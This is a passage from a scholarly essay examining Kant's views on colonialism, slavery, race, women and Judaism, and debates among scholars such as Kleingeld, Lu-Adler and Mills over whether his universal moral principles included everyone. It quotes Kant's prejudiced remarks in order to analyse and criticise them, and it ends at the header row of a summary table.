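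Kant based this attack on a new category of law, cosmopolitan right. Lawyers already distinguished the law within a state from the law between states. Cosmopolitan right covers dealings between states and foreign individuals or peoples, including peoples without a state. It allows a stranger to approach a foreign country and offer to trade or talk without meeting hostility. The inhabitants may turn him away, unless this would cause his death, and he has no right to stay. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant applies this to land used by shepherds and hunters, naming the Khoekhoe of southern Africa, the Tungusi of Siberia and most American nations. Europeans may settle there only by a contract that does not exploit the inhabitants' ignorance (6:353). He also rejects the excuse that colonisation brings civilisation to such peoples.

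Kleingeld thinks Kant had given up the racial ranking by this time. He had earlier defended European rule on the ground that other races could not rule themselves. He now hoped that distant parts of the world would enter into peaceful relations and bring these under public laws, which requires people who can keep treaties and run their own affairs. He credited Native American warriors with as much courage as medieval knights. He also left out of his *Anthropology* (1798) the descriptions of the races' characters that he had given in his lectures for years.

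### Did he give up the ranking?

Lu-Adler accepts that Kant turned against colonialism but denies that he became an egalitarian about race. She points out that the argument that he did is indirect, because it assumes that only a new belief in equality could explain his criticism of colonialism. She and the political theorist Inés Valdez propose another explanation. By the mid-1790s, France and its neighbours were at war, and Britain, Spain and France were fighting over St Domingo. Colonies and slavery were feeding these wars, so Kant had reason to oppose both for the sake of peace in Europe, even if he cared little about the slaves.

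Her best evidence is Kant's remark in *Toward Perpetual Peace* that "the worst of this" is that the trading states make no profit from their violence. He says the Sugar Islands serve only to train sailors for the navy, and so to carry on wars in Europe. Although this sounds like a complaint about bad business, Kant adds in brackets that a moral judge would call the lack of profit the best part, and the remark comes straight after his attack on injustice towards the inhabitants. Kleingeld replies that opponents of slavery often added practical arguments to persuade readers who were unmoved by moral ones.

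A draft for the essay supports her. In it, Kant calls the trade in Africans a violation "in itself" of the hospitality of black peoples, and says that its consequences make it worse still. These include European fleets that bury masses of people at the bottom of the sea and leave whole peoples to starve (23:174). Bernasconi objects that Kant left the remark about the slave trade out of the published version, though Govedarica and Smajević Roljić suggest that he may have done so to keep the section short. Lu-Adler objects that hospitality protects the visitor, here the European, but the published rules on settlement clearly protect the people whose land it is. It is still odd that Kant called kidnapping and selling people a breach of hospitality, when he had much stronger terms for it in his moral philosophy.

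Lu-Adler is more convincing about slavery in the *Metaphysics of Morals*. Kant says there that nobody can make himself a slave by contract, since a person who gave up all his freedom could no longer keep a contract (6:283). He mentions the Africans on the plantations, who had signed no contract, to show that a master could use up a worker until he died if the worker's contract set no limits (6:330). Elsewhere in the book, he lists black slaves among the goods for sale on the Guinea coast without comment (6:288). His principles clearly condemn what he describes. If a person cannot become property even by agreeing to it, a kidnapper cannot make him property by force. Kant also says that a criminal's bondage cannot pass to his children, because they have done nothing to deserve it, and the same is true of every child born on a plantation. But he doesn't draw these conclusions himself.

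Kleingeld reasonably answers that Kant rarely announced a change of mind on any subject, so the lack of a retraction proves little. Publishers reprinted Kant's race essays until 1799 with the insults intact, but this may show only that he took no trouble over old work. The *Anthropology* is harder for Kleingeld to explain. In it, Kant refers readers who want to know about the character of the races to a 1796 book by Christoph Girtanner (7:320), in which Lu-Adler finds claims about Americans and Africans similar to those in Kant's essays.

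Kant seems to have changed his mind about racial mixing. A student had earlier recorded him as saying that nature's purpose would be lost if mixed-race children became common, and he had said separately that mixing would degrade the whites. In 1798 he wrote that nature "intended" the races to assimilate when they mix, while it makes people within one race ever more various. Bernasconi still reads this as opposition to mixing. Kleingeld reads it as a sign that Kant had dropped his objection. Govedarica and Smajević Roljić agree with her about what the words mean, although they think he had never objected on racist grounds.

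By 1795 Kant no longer thought that Europeans were entitled to rule other peoples, and his stated reason was that they were wronging those peoples. It is harder to show that he gave up the racial ranking behind his earlier view. He could have recognised these peoples' rights without thinking them equally capable, as he did with women, to whom he granted freedom and equality as human beings while keeping them under a guardian. Still, he had held that Africans and Indigenous Americans could not govern themselves, and he could hardly go on believing this while proposing to make treaties with them. He may have kept a lower opinion of their talents for science or steady work, since cosmopolitan right does not depend on those talents. This is a smaller change than some of his admirers describe, but a larger one than Lu-Adler allows.

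Gani (2025), in *Kant as Methodology*, asks why Kant, who had come to condemn slavery, said so little about the enslaved people who freed themselves. He followed the French Revolution closely and defended its spirit in print after many of its German supporters had turned away. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, after rebels on St Domingo had forced French officials there to do so. Kant mentioned the Sugar Islands in print in 1795, but only to say that they were cruel and made little profit.

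## Jews and Judaism

Kant relied on travel books for his claims about Africans, but he knew Jews personally. His student Marcus Herz, later a physician in Berlin, took part in the public defence of Kant's dissertation in 1770, and Kant first set out the problem behind the *Critique of Pure Reason* in a letter to him. Moses Mendelssohn (1729–1786), the best-known Jewish philosopher of the age and an observant Jew, visited Königsberg in 1777. Kant wrote to Herz afterwards that he wished he had such a man there for company. Yet he also wrote that Judaism is not a religion, that it should die a gentle death and that most Jews had earned a reputation for cheating.

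Kant connects his view of Judaism with autonomy, one of his central ideas. He contrasts the moral law, which reason gives itself, with "statutory" laws, which are laws only because someone has decreed them. He associates Christianity, in its original purpose, with the moral law, and uses Judaism as his example of a faith made up of statutes. If he could not explain autonomy without this example, a reader could not simply remove the offensive passages and keep the rest.

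### "Really not a religion at all"

In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant argues that true religion is the recognition of our moral duties as divine commands, and that creeds and rituals may help people towards it but have no worth of their own. He describes the history of the church as a slow change from statutory faith to moral faith, and he wants that history to begin with Christianity. He therefore calls the Jewish faith "a collection of mere statutory laws" that served to found a state, and says that Judaism is "really not a religion at all" (6:125).

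Kant first argues that Jewish law requires only outward acts, which a state could enforce. He grants that the Ten Commandments are morally valid, but says they too require only outward observance. This does not fit the last commandment, which forbids coveting a neighbour's house or wife, since a court cannot punish a desire. He also objects that Jewish law offers rewards and punishments only in this world, and extends them to descendants who took no part in the deeds. Kozyra (2022), in *Kant and Spinoza on the Old Covenant*, points out that Kant does not mention the biblical prophets Ezekiel and Jeremiah, who had rejected the punishment of children for their fathers' sins.

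Kant adds that there can be no religion without belief in a future life, and that Judaism "in its purity" has no such belief. He knew that a Jewish philosopher had defended the immortality of the soul, because he had criticised the argument of Mendelssohn's *Phaedo* (1767) in the *Critique of Pure Reason*. He accepts that individual Jews may have come to believe in an afterlife, but says that the belief was never part of Jewish law. The requirement is also odd because, in the preface to the book where he sets it, Kant says that morality needs no incentive except the law itself. By that standard, people who obeyed God without hoping for heaven might seem to have purer motives than Christians who expected a reward there.

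Finally, Kant says that the Jews, as a chosen people, shut out the rest of humanity, and that their enmity towards other peoples brought enmity in return. Kravitz (2025), in *„Philosophie” und „Judentum*, notes that this stereotype is at least as old as the Roman historian Tacitus. Kant also warns against making too much of the Jews' worship of one God without images. Three years earlier, in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, he had called the ban on images perhaps the most sublime passage in the Jewish law and compared its effect with that of the moral law (5:274). He had also referred there to the Jews' "religion" without objecting to the word.

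Kant protects his definition of Judaism by saying that any moral teachings added to it, early or late, do not belong to Judaism "as such". He credits much of the moral thought of later Judaism to the Greeks. No evidence could count against a definition used in this way, and the same is true of his view of learned women. He judges Judaism by its oldest laws but Christianity by the best intentions of its founder. He gives a long and bitter list of what Christians had done, including the Crusades and the persecution of fellow believers, but says that none of it changes Christianity's first intention, which was to introduce a pure moral faith. He even traces the strife to concessions that the first Christians made to win over the Jews and that later Christians mistook for part of the faith.

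### The "euthanasia" of Judaism

In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), Kant wrote that the "euthanasia of Judaism" is pure moral religion (7:53). He meant the end of a set of religious laws, not of the people who kept them. In his time "euthanasia" meant an easy death, and he used it elsewhere of ideas, as when he warned that founding ethics on happiness would be the euthanasia of all morals (6:378). The phrase is shocking now because the Nazis later used the word for a programme of murder.

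Kant praised Lazarus Bendavid, a Jewish philosopher who had taught Kant's philosophy in Vienna, for proposing that Jews publicly adopt the religion of Jesus. Kant thought this would show that they were fit for full civil rights. Bendavid had in fact urged Jews to give up their ceremonial laws and return to what he considered the pure teaching of Moses.

Kravitz argues that such remarks go beyond personal resentment, because Kant makes the disappearance of Judaism a moral task and demands it in the name of reason, whereas earlier writers had demanded it in the name of Christianity. Kant also expected Christians to outgrow their statutes, and said that churches offer God a "pseudo-service" when they teach that their statutes are the only route to salvation. But he wanted Jews to reach moral religion through Jesus, and did not ask Christians to go through another faith.

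### A "nation of cheaters"

The remark about cheating comes from a footnote in the *Anthropology* (1798), in a chapter on mental weaknesses. Kant is attacking the saying "honest but stupid", which implies that anyone clever enough to cheat would do so. He replies that the cheat is the real fool, because people despise him. His example is "the Palestinians living among us", meaning the Jews, most of whom he says have earned a "not unfounded reputation" for cheating through their "spirit of usury" (7:205–206). He describes them as a nation of merchants, bound by an old superstition, who seek no civil honour and make up for this by outwitting the people who protect them. *(A Nation of Merchants) On Jews, Kant or Borat* (Braiterman, 2017) quotes the passage more fully, including Kant's comment that lecturing such people about honesty is a "futile undertaking" and his turn instead to how a nation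 of merchants could have arisen.

Kant gives "the Jews in Poland" as his example of unproductive merchants. *Kant, Fichte, and the Jews in Poland* (Ben-Yehoshua 2025) shows that this was a poor choice. The Prussian official Christian Wilhelm Dohm, who campaigned for Jewish civil rights, reported in 1781 that Jews in Poland were more likely than those in Germany to work in crafts, because the law there left them freer to do so. Salomon Maimon, a philosopher who grew up in Poland-Lithuania and was a critic of Jewish tradition, wrote that people rarely accused Polish Jews of fraud. Bendavid described the Jews of Austrian Poland as good citizens in the same publication that Kant cites in *The Conflict of the Faculties*. Kant seems to have preferred Johann Philipp Carosi, a geologist whose travel book disparaged Polish Jews, since a note among his papers reads "On the Jews: Carosi".

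The Kant scholar Reinhard Brandt suggests that Kant mentioned Poland to avoid insulting Mendelssohn and Herz. Ben-Yehoshua agrees that the choice looks calculated, because it let Kant use the stereotype while exempting the Jews he knew. If so, Kant's friendships did little to correct his view of Jews. Kant's complaint about civil honour is also unfair, because Prussia kept Jews out of public office and most guilds. He had reasoned better in 1784, when he blamed guardians for the dependence of their wards.

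### Where Kant found his picture

Many scholars trace Kant's account of Judaism to Baruch Spinoza, the Dutch philosopher whose Jewish community in Amsterdam expelled him in 1656. In his *Theological-Political Treatise* (1670), Spinoza said that the books of Moses promise only worldly goods and that their laws were meant for the Hebrew state. Kozyra found substantial similarities between the two philosophers in *Kant on the Jews and their Religion* (2020), but changed his mind after rereading the *Treatise*. Spinoza also writes there that God revealed the law to Moses, that Moses wanted people to obey out of devotion rather than fear, and that both Testaments teach charity above all. Kozyra concludes that Kant and Spinoza disagree on almost everything beyond the political character of the law. It is also uncertain how much of Spinoza Kant had read.

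Martin Luther is a more likely source, at least indirectly, since Kant was raised Lutheran. Luther said that the law of Moses did not bind Christians, and compared it to the *Sachsenspiegel*, a medieval code of Saxon law. But he still accepted the Old Testament as God's revelation. Kant thought this inconsistent. He argued that if the law was merely the law of one state, Christians need not accept that state's entire holy book as a revelation to all humanity (6:166).

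Kant went further than his teachers by denying that Judaism was a religion at all. Kozyra (2022), in *Kant, Anti-Supersessionism, and the Holocaust*, compares him with other writers of the German Enlightenment, such as Herder and the playwright Gotthold Ephraim Lessing, and finds that nearly all of them saw some real connection between Judaism and Christianity. Lessing, for instance, treated Judaism as an early stage in humanity's moral education. Even the theologian Johann Semler, from whom Kant supposedly copied his view, called Judaism a mixture of moral religion and politics. Kant therefore cannot have absorbed his extreme position simply by living when he did.

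However, the comparison concerns theology, and a writer could respect the Old Testament and still dislike Jews. Kant was milder on civil rights than some of his followers. In 1793 Johann Gottlieb Fichte wrote that Jews should not have civil rights unless one could cut off their heads and replace them with others free of Jewish ideas.

### Mendelssohn's revealed legislation

Kant may have drawn support from Mendelssohn. Mendelssohn wrote in *Jerusalem* (1783) that Judaism has no revealed religion in the Christian sense, only revealed legislation. In his view, God gave Israel laws to live by at Sinai, but no doctrines that people must believe to be saved. Kant read the book with enthusiasm and told Mendelssohn that it announced a great reform. Kozyra thinks this enthusiasm was premature and that Mendelssohn's continued orthodoxy later disappointed Kant.

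Kant kept Mendelssohn's claim that the revealed part of Judaism is law but dropped what Mendelssohn said about its rational part. Mendelssohn thought that Jews also hold the truths of natural religion, such as the existence and providence of God. Everyone can know these truths by reason, so revelation did not have to supply them. The ceremonies were meant to keep Jews thinking about them. He also thought non-Jews could be saved without adopting Judaism, which makes it hard to accuse his Judaism of excluding the rest of humanity.

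Mendelssohn also denied that outward conformity was enough. According to Kravitz, he argued that neither church nor state may use coercion on people's principles and convictions, and his theory of the state was partly meant to make room for Jews to live as Jews. A Jew who keeps the Sabbath because he has thought about it and believes he ought to is not just obeying orders. Kant could have recognized this, since he says in the preface to his book on religion that the command to obey the authorities is itself moral, so a person can obey even a statute out of duty. He might have replied that reason shows why we need a state but not why anyone should avoid pork. But he allowed Christian churches to have statutes as a means to moral faith, and *Judaism and the Contingency of Religious Law in Kant's Religion* (2020) argues that he refused Jewish law the same role.

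Mendelssohn was defending Judaism to Christian readers who admired reason, so his account was not neutral. Many rabbis would have rejected his claim that Judaism has no binding doctrines. But Kant knew the account, and it directly contradicted the claim that a faith built around law must lack a moral religion.

Mendelssohn had also given Kant a reason to separate the two faiths. Christians wanted Mendelssohn to convert, and he answered that Christianity rests on Judaism as an upper storey rests on the ground floor, so they were asking him to pull down the storey that held up their own. Kant calls this a clever use of a weak point in the usual picture of Christianity (6:166). If Christianity owes nothing essential to Judaism, Mendelssohn's objection fails. This explains why Kant would welcome so complete a break, though it does not show that he invented his view to win the argument.

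### Does autonomy need a Jewish opposite?

Michael Mack argues in *German Idealism and the Jew* (2003) that Kant's hostility toward Jews and Judaism is central to his philosophy. In his reading, Kant explains autonomy as freedom from worldly inclinations and presents Jews as remaining tied to them, so that becoming rational means leaving behind whatever is Jewish. *Genealogies of race and religion in Kant* (2026) argues that race is constitutive of Kant's philosophy, and that race and religion combine in his picture of Jews as the fundamental outsiders of modern Christian Europe.

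The *Groundwork* is strong evidence against Mack's view of Kant's ethics. It sets out the contrast between autonomy and external law in 1785, eight years before the book on religion, and Judaism plays no part in the argument. Kant's opponents there are philosophers who base morality on happiness, moral feeling, perfection or the will of God. A Lutheran who tells the truth only because he fears hell would illustrate obedience to an external law as well as any Jew would. Kant was already prejudiced when he wrote the *Groundwork*, since he had told students in his early lectures that the Talmud lets Jews deceive outsiders, but his argument does not use that prejudice as a premise.

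The claim about race is partly right. Kant's theory of skin colour does not make Jews a separate race. He also blamed their supposed dishonesty on their laws and way of life, whereas he thought that Africans had inherited too little drive to work. Since he expected Jews to adopt a moral religion, he cannot have considered them incapable of it by birth. But he called people whose families had lived in Germany for centuries "Palestinians". In 1789 he praised Maimon as one of his most acute critics, but in a 1794 letter he complained that Maimon was trying to improve on his philosophy, which he said Jews like to do to gain importance at others' expense. Maimon had already stopped living by Jewish law, so Kant was disparaging him as a Jew by descent.

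Kant's cosmopolitanism cannot simply be set against his prejudices about Jews, because he used this universal ideal to find fault with them. Bernasconi (2020), in *Saul Ascher's Critique of Fichte's Novel Form of Anti-Judaism*, notes that in lectures of 1793 Kant criticised the Jews for failing to embrace cosmopolitanism. He did so while European states were still refusing to treat them as equal citizens.

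Kant's hostility to Judaism is harder to remove from his philosophy of religion. *Kant's Religion as a Response to the Pantheism Controversy* reads his *Religion* as promoting Christianity, in a broad sense, as the best historical vehicle for rational religion. Kant thought that we can please God only by following our own moral reason, and First Things' *A Rabbi for Christians* (2024) observes that he set his ideas in opposition to Judaism. If Judaism was already a moral religion, his history of the church has to begin earlier, and Christianity was not the complete revolution he describes. A Kantian could revise the history and keep the principle that moral worth depends on why we act. The prophets who condemned sacrifices offered by unjust people could serve as early examples of that principle.

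### Jewish Kantians

Many Jewish philosophers did revise it. Kozyra reports that Christoph Schulte, a historian of the Jewish Enlightenment, called Kant's philosophy the "godfather" of Reform Judaism. Kravitz attributes Kant's appeal to his universalism, which promised a morality in which being Jewish was no obstacle. Moritz Lazarus argued in 1898 that in Jewish ethics God commands an act because it is moral, not the other way around.

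Hermann Cohen (1842–1918), who led the revival of Kant's philosophy at the University of Marburg, made the fullest attempt to connect Kant's ethics with Judaism. In a 1910 essay on the inner relations between Kant's philosophy and Judaism, he argued that Jewish thinkers, like Kant, had based ethics on reason rather than happiness. He thought that Kant had misjudged Judaism partly because of Spinoza. In *Religion of Reason out of the Sources of Judaism*, published after his death, Cohen emphasized the biblical laws that protect the stranger. He argued that these laws, by requiring Israelites to treat foreigners justly, taught them to see foreigners as fellow human beings. He credited the prophets with extending this idea to a single humanity under one God.

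Cohen thus used Kant's ethics to defend the religion that Kant had presented as its opposite. He could not have done this if the ethics depended on Kant's disparagement of Judaism. But his defence accepts Kant's standard, and a reader might think he valued in Judaism mainly what a Kantian could approve. Mendelssohn had conceded less. He kept the ceremonial law because he believed God had given it to his people, and he did not think he had to show that reason required it of everyone.

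## Did Kant's "every human being" include everyone?

Cohen could use Kant's ethics to defend Judaism because he took it to apply to Jews as much as to anyone else. Most critics of Kant's views on women or race similarly assume that his ethics covered the people he disparaged. They argue that he violated his own humanity formula by ranking races, or his own principle of an innate right to freedom by giving husbands command over their wives. This criticism works only if the assumption is right. If Kant wrote "every human being" and meant every white man, then his verdicts on everybody else were consistent with his principle, and the principle itself was prejudiced.

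The dispute is therefore about whom the principle applies to. Kleingeld named the two main positions in 2007. On one reading, Kant was an inconsistent egalitarian, whose principles cover everyone but whose prejudices contradict them. On the other, he was a consistent inegalitarian, who meant his principles to apply fully only to white men.

### Persons and sub-persons

The philosopher Emmanuel Eze argued in the 1990s that Kant openly assigned different moral worth to different races, but few readers have found this in the texts. Charles Mills, a political philosopher who wrote mainly about race, made a stronger case that Kant's views on race and morality were consistent, beginning with a 2005 essay called "Kant's *Untermenschen*" (German for "subhumans"). In a later paper, which Lu-Adler quotes, Mills compares the claim that all biological humans, whatever their race, are equally persons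 with the claim that black people and Native Americans are natural slaves. He says that anyone "of the most minimal intelligence" would have noticed the contradiction, and that Kant had one of the best minds in the history of philosophy. Mills finds it more plausible that Kant's views did not contradict each other, because Kant did not think that every human being was a person.

On this reading, Kant recognised a class of beings between persons and things. He considered them human, consistent with his theory that all races descend from one stock, but thought they lacked the capacity for self-government that gives a person dignity. Mills calls them "sub-persons" and includes white women as well as people of other races. In *Black Radical Kantianism*, Mills (2019) concludes that Kant's universal statements should be "translated as restricted in their scope to the white male minority". Restricted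 this way, the humanity formula would forbid us to use white men merely as means but would not specify what we may do to everyone else.

Mills admits that Kant never mentions such a class. He presents it as a reconstruction that makes better sense of Kant's writings as a whole, and he finds support for it in Robert Louden's *Kant's Impure Ethics* (2000), which emphasises how much Kant needed to know about human beings to apply his pure principles. If Kant believed that the races differed permanently in their capacities, Mills reasons, he would have applied the principles to them differently. Louden speaks only of groups that Kant placed in a "pre-moral" stage of development, which suggests that they might later leave it, but Mills replies that Kant considered their inferiority permanent. A journal referee objected that Kant thought all human beings fell short of the moral law, so that other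 races differed from whites only in degree. Mills answered that Kant thought Africans and Native Americans could not achieve autonomy at all.

There is little evidence for this limit. When Kant said that these peoples could not govern themselves, he was talking about political rule and steady work, not moral autonomy, which he thought people could have with little talent or education. He even expressed confidence in children's moral knowledge.

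In *Kant's Alleged Racism*, a 2016 letter to Mills, Geismann argues that personhood has no degrees. Kant defines a person as someone whose actions we can impute to him (6:223), and this is as true of the stupid or the wicked as of anyone else. Geismann compares a sub-person to a woman who is "only a bit pregnant". He goes too far when he adds that he has never found a syllable in Kant that points towards unequal treatment, since Kant's remarks in the 1780s about slavery and European rule do. Those remarks are ugly, but they do not deny that the people concerned are persons.

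Kant's complaints about other races may even imply that their members are persons. Basevich (2020), in *Reckoning with Kant on Race*, points out that when Kant accuses them of failing to establish a lawful political order, he presupposes that they should have done so. Only a being who can act for reasons can fail in this way. She concludes that Kant could rank the races and still regard all their members as rational agents.

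In the Doctrine of Right, Kant sorts duties by the kinds of beings who might stand in legal relations to us. A class of sub-persons would belong under one possible kind, beings who have duties but no rights. He leaves this category empty because its members would be "human beings without personality (serfs, slaves)" (6:241). Ramsauer (2023), in *Kant's Racism as a Philosophical Problem*, takes him to mean that no such human beings exist. Lu-Adler thinks he means only that slaves as Roman law defined them have no legal personality, so a theory of rights does not cover them. On either reading, Kant's examples are legal conditions, and he does not assign any race to the category. He does allow that someone can lose his personality, but the cause he gives is a crime (6:283).

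This evidence dates from 1797, by which time Kant may have dropped his ranking of the races. But Lu-Adler finds similar claims about slaves in a student's notes from 1784, when Kant was certainly still teaching that ranking. Mills's case therefore depends almost entirely on the argument that Kant was too intelligent to contradict himself so badly.

### The principle without the prejudice

Most Kant scholars accept that he contradicted himself. According to Wood, the philosophers Thomas Hill and Bernard Boxill hold that Kant thought other races inferior but also had basic philosophical grounds for treating all human beings as equals, and that only the second view matters for Kantian ethics. Louden called the offending remarks "private prejudices" and said that Kant's theory was stronger than them. David McCabe wrote in 2019 that the theory unambiguously gives equal status to all rational beings,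 and that Kant's opinions about race are "not worthy of our serious attention".

These scholars can point out that Kant wrote his principle for every rational being, including any who might not be human. It would be strange for a principle that broad to leave out most of the people on earth. But they still have to explain how Kant could have missed the problem, which is the difficulty Mills raised.

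In a 2016 paper, Lucy Allais, a specialist in Kant's philosophy, agrees with Mills that the contradiction is striking, but she thinks we should learn from it instead of explaining it away. In her view, racism can persist against the evidence, and people can rationalise an irrational antipathy without noticing that it conflicts with their other beliefs. In *Kant's A Priori Philosophy and His Racism* (2019), she adds an example from Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland. Douglass observed in 1852 that by passing laws to punish slaves for disobedience, slaveholders acknowledged that a slave was a "moral, intellectual and responsible being". They could see that slaves were people and still refuse to treat them that way.

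The example weakens Mills's argument considerably. The men who wrote those laws were not all stupid, yet they held a slave responsible as a person in court while buying and selling him as property. If whole legislatures could hold such an obvious contradiction, we do not need a hidden category of sub-persons to explain how Kant could hold it too.

### Neutral words and unstated exceptions

Kleingeld disagrees with both sides. She thinks McCabe cannot answer Mills simply by quoting Kant's universal language, because Mills grants that the language is universal but claims that Kant used it narrowly. Varden thinks it "somewhat unfair" to accuse Kant of saying one thing and meaning another, especially since German has separate words for a human being (*Mensch*) and a man (*Mann*), while English long used "man" for both. But Kleingeld shows that Kant shifts from human beings to men without saying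 so. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he describes *Menschen* who are wicked from childhood and grow worse until their *Mannesjahre*, their years of manhood (5:99–100). In the Doctrine of Right, he says that the children of a household grow up to be their own masters (6:282), although by his own account the daughters never do.

A more disturbing case is the remark in the 1782 geography lecture that the Mandinka could work in heat that no *Mensch* (human being) can endure. Kant did not doubt that they belonged to the human species, so *Mensch* here must mean only some human beings, presumably people like those in the lecture room. Kleingeld adds that her point holds even if the wording is the student's. Either Kant or the student used the word in a way that excluded Africans.

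Kleingeld also describes a Dutch legal case. In the nineteenth century, the law gave the vote to "Netherlanders" who met certain conditions, such as paying enough tax. Aletta Jacobs, a physician, was the first woman to meet them, but in 1883 the country's highest court refused to let her vote. It reasoned that "Netherlander" had to mean only men, because a law that included women would have stated this clearly. Canada's Supreme Court came to the same conclusion in a similar case. Yet Jacobs still had to pay her taxes, so the Dutch authorities counted her as a Netherlander for taxation but not for voting. Kleingeld concludes that we can't tell from a general word alone whom a writer meant to include, and have to look at what he assumed and how he applied the word.

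The wording still matters because it gave Jacobs grounds for her claim. Olympe de Gouges had used the same strategy in revolutionary France when she claimed the rights of man for women, but she failed and was guillotined. If the Dutch law had specified "men", or the French declaration "males", neither woman would have had a text to appeal to.

### The argument against slavery

To show that Kant contradicted himself, one therefore has to find what he said about the people in question. For slavery, Kleingeld finds it in his second essay on race, which appeared in 1785, the same year as the *Groundwork*. Her argument has these steps:

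1. All human races share the properties that are essential to human beings as such (8:99).
2. Rational nature is one of these properties.
3. A being with rational nature is an end in itself, so nobody may use it merely as a means (4:429–430).
4. Therefore nobody may use a member of any race merely as a means.
5. To hold people as slaves is to use them merely as means.
6. Therefore nobody may hold a member of any race as a slave.

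Anyone who accepts the premises and also condones the enslavement of Africans contradicts himself. Kant states the first premise almost word for word when he writes that human beings "do not differ with regard to these properties", which is his reason for leaving the properties out of a discussion of race. Mills would have to reject the claim that rational nature, in the sense that gives someone dignity, belongs to human beings as such. But Kant regularly describes human beings as rational animals, and he sometimes bases the ban on using people merely as means on nothing more than their being human. The claim about slavery is hardly controversial, since a slave is treated as a tool.

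Kleingeld notes that this argument uses Kant's principles as he stated them, without the assumptions he made in applying them. It therefore shows what he was committed to, but not that he was thinking of Africans when he wrote the humanity formula. She finds it hard to believe that in 1787 he sincerely taught racism in his geography and anthropology classes, yet sincerely defended equality before and after class while working on the *Critique of Practical Reason*. More probably, he wrote in general terms and took for granted exceptions that became visible only when he discussed particular groups.

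Kleingeld therefore thinks we should keep both the general wording and the unstated exceptions in view. If we translate the principle as Mills proposes, we can no longer say that Kant violated it. That would also be a problem for Mills, who wants to use Kant's ideas against racism. If we put the prejudices aside as McCabe proposes, we make Kant sound like an egalitarian. Kleingeld warns against writing that Kant thought every citizen entitled to cast "his or her vote", because he denied women the vote. She also warns against writing that the categorical imperative requires white males to act only on maxims they can will as laws for white males, because that hides the conflict between Kant's wording and his practice.

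Mills might reply that if Kant always made the same exceptions, they were part of what he meant. I think this reply fails because of how Kant justified the principle. A police officer who stops only poor drivers for speeding is enforcing the speed limit unfairly, not enforcing a different law, because the reason for the limit applies to rich drivers too. Kant's reason for forbidding us to use people merely as means is that people have a rational nature. He never gave a reason for an exception, and his essay on race implies that no such reason could exist.

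### Whether there is a contradiction at all

Lu-Adler agrees with Mills that Kant was consistent, but she does not rely on a class of sub-persons. In her book *Kant, Race, and Racism* (2023), as Kleingeld explains in her review for the journal *Mind*, she distinguishes three levels at which Kant discusses human beings. In his physical geography, he treats them as embodied creatures living in particular places; in his anthropology, as rational animals who act freely and can improve themselves; and in his pure moral philosophy, only as rational beings. Lu-Adler argues that claims at different levels are about different things, so Kant's moral principle and his defence of racial slavery are "perfectly consistent".

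In her earlier article, Lu-Adler suggests why Kant might have kept these subjects apart. He distinguished between a species as a collection of individuals and a species as a series of generations. Humanity as a series of generations can develop its talents even if most individuals never do (8:18). Kant recommended that anyone who despaired of progress should look at nations and states over a long period instead of at individuals, much as Copernicus made sense of the planets by changing his point of view (7:83–84). Someone who takes this view of history could concede that slavery wrongs the slaves and still pass over it as a stage in the progress of civilisation. Lu-Adler thinks that Kant did this, and that he was morally indifferent to slavery, neither approving of it nor condemning it.

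This may well explain why he could lecture about plantations so calmly, but it does not remove the contradiction. Kleingeld replies that if Kant reaches the idea of a rational being by abstracting from particular people, those people still have everything the idea contains, so a rule for all rational beings also covers them. She adds that the *Metaphysics of Morals*, which is also part of Kant's moral philosophy, explicitly applies his principles to human beings.

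Her most important objection concerns the *Groundwork* itself. A purely rational being would follow the moral law automatically, so it would need no commands. Kant speaks of imperatives because human beings also have desires that conflict with the law. The man who makes a false promise in Kant's example is short of money, a problem that a being without a body would not have. The principle was about embodied people from the beginning, and Kant had said that people of every race are human.

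Ramsauer doubts the contradiction on other grounds. Mills calls it "flagrant", Allais "startling" and McCabe "gross", although they disagree about what follows from it, and Ramsauer asks which statements are supposed to conflict. He accepts that the humanity formula rules out slavery, the obvious candidate, but denies that Kant's racist remarks endorse it. He reads Kant's remark that Americans and Africans serve only as slaves as a claim that they would be good at nothing else, and in Kant's moral philosophy, someone's aptitude for a task never gives others the right to force him to do it. In a note from the 1770s, Kant also wrote that people may live under others as slaves or minors through coercion and prejudice, but that "all these evils must come to an end one day" (15:230). Ramsauer adds that Mills argues in a circle, because he infers a hidden class of sub-persons from a flagrant contradiction,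 but the contradiction is flagrant only if one already assumes that Kant denied some people full personhood.

Ramsauer is right about the note on serving as slaves, taken by itself. His defence works less well for the lectures on the Mandinka and the Sugar Islands, where Kant takes the buyer's point of view. According to notes from 1791–92, Kant also said that Africans "seem to be made to serve others". A teacher who talks like this is treating slavery as acceptable, even if he never says that it is permissible. The contradiction is therefore mostly between a principle and an attitude, which is easier to overlook than a contradiction between two explicit statements.

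Ramsauer's other candidate is political inequality. If Kant thought most of humanity was unfit to govern, he presumably would not have given everyone an equal share in government, but he did not think moral equality required this. He says the dependence of women and servants is "in no way opposed to their freedom and equality as human beings" (6:315), and he still denies them the vote. Ramsauer calls him a consistent formal egalitarian, who believed in the equal dignity of all persons but understood it so abstractly that it is "almost entirely useless as an antidote" to racism. If so, removing the restriction Mills attributes to Kant and counting everyone as a person would not be enough. Ramsauer also has doubts about simply supplying Kant's theory with better facts, a remedy he associates with Hill and Boxill, because a group's claim to equality would then seem to depend on the outcome of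 research into its abilities.

This is a serious warning for anyone who expects the word "dignity" to settle political questions. But a principle that forbids slavery is still useful to a slave. Kant may also have been wrong to deny a contradiction, since philosophers can misjudge what their principles imply. Scholars still disagree about whether equal freedom allows any adult to be a passive citizen. Even if it does, Kant needed his additional claim about women's nature to exclude all of them on this ground.

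### What the texts settle

Kant's texts show that he did not regard women as sub-persons, since he says that passive citizens are free and equal as human beings and counts all women among them. They also show that he considered all races human and thought that they shared whatever is essential to being human. Mills cites no passage in which Kant says that some human beings are not persons. By the later 1790s, Kant also wrote that peoples of Africa, Asia and America had rights against European settlers.

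We cannot tell from the texts whom Kant had in mind in 1785 when he wrote about "every" human being, but his remark in the *Groundwork* about the South Sea Islanders gives a clue. His criticism of them makes sense only if they too have a duty to develop their talents. He evidently thought that the moral law bound them, but he was much slower to ask what it entitled them to. Similarly, the Dutch state taxed Aletta Jacobs, and Kant held women responsible for their actions while keeping them under guardians.

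## What the cases have in common and where they differ

If Kant's principle covers everyone, an unstated limit on its scope cannot explain his verdicts, and each must depend on something he added. The table lists the central verdict from each of the five cases. Women and servants have separate rows because Kant denied them the vote on different grounds. At least one of his contemporaries disagreed with each verdict, even the one on servants. The French constitution of 1793, which never came into force, would have given the vote to almost all adult men, including servants.

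| Kant's verdict | Premise that carries it | Kind of premise | Who rejected the verdict at the time | Did Kant revise it? |
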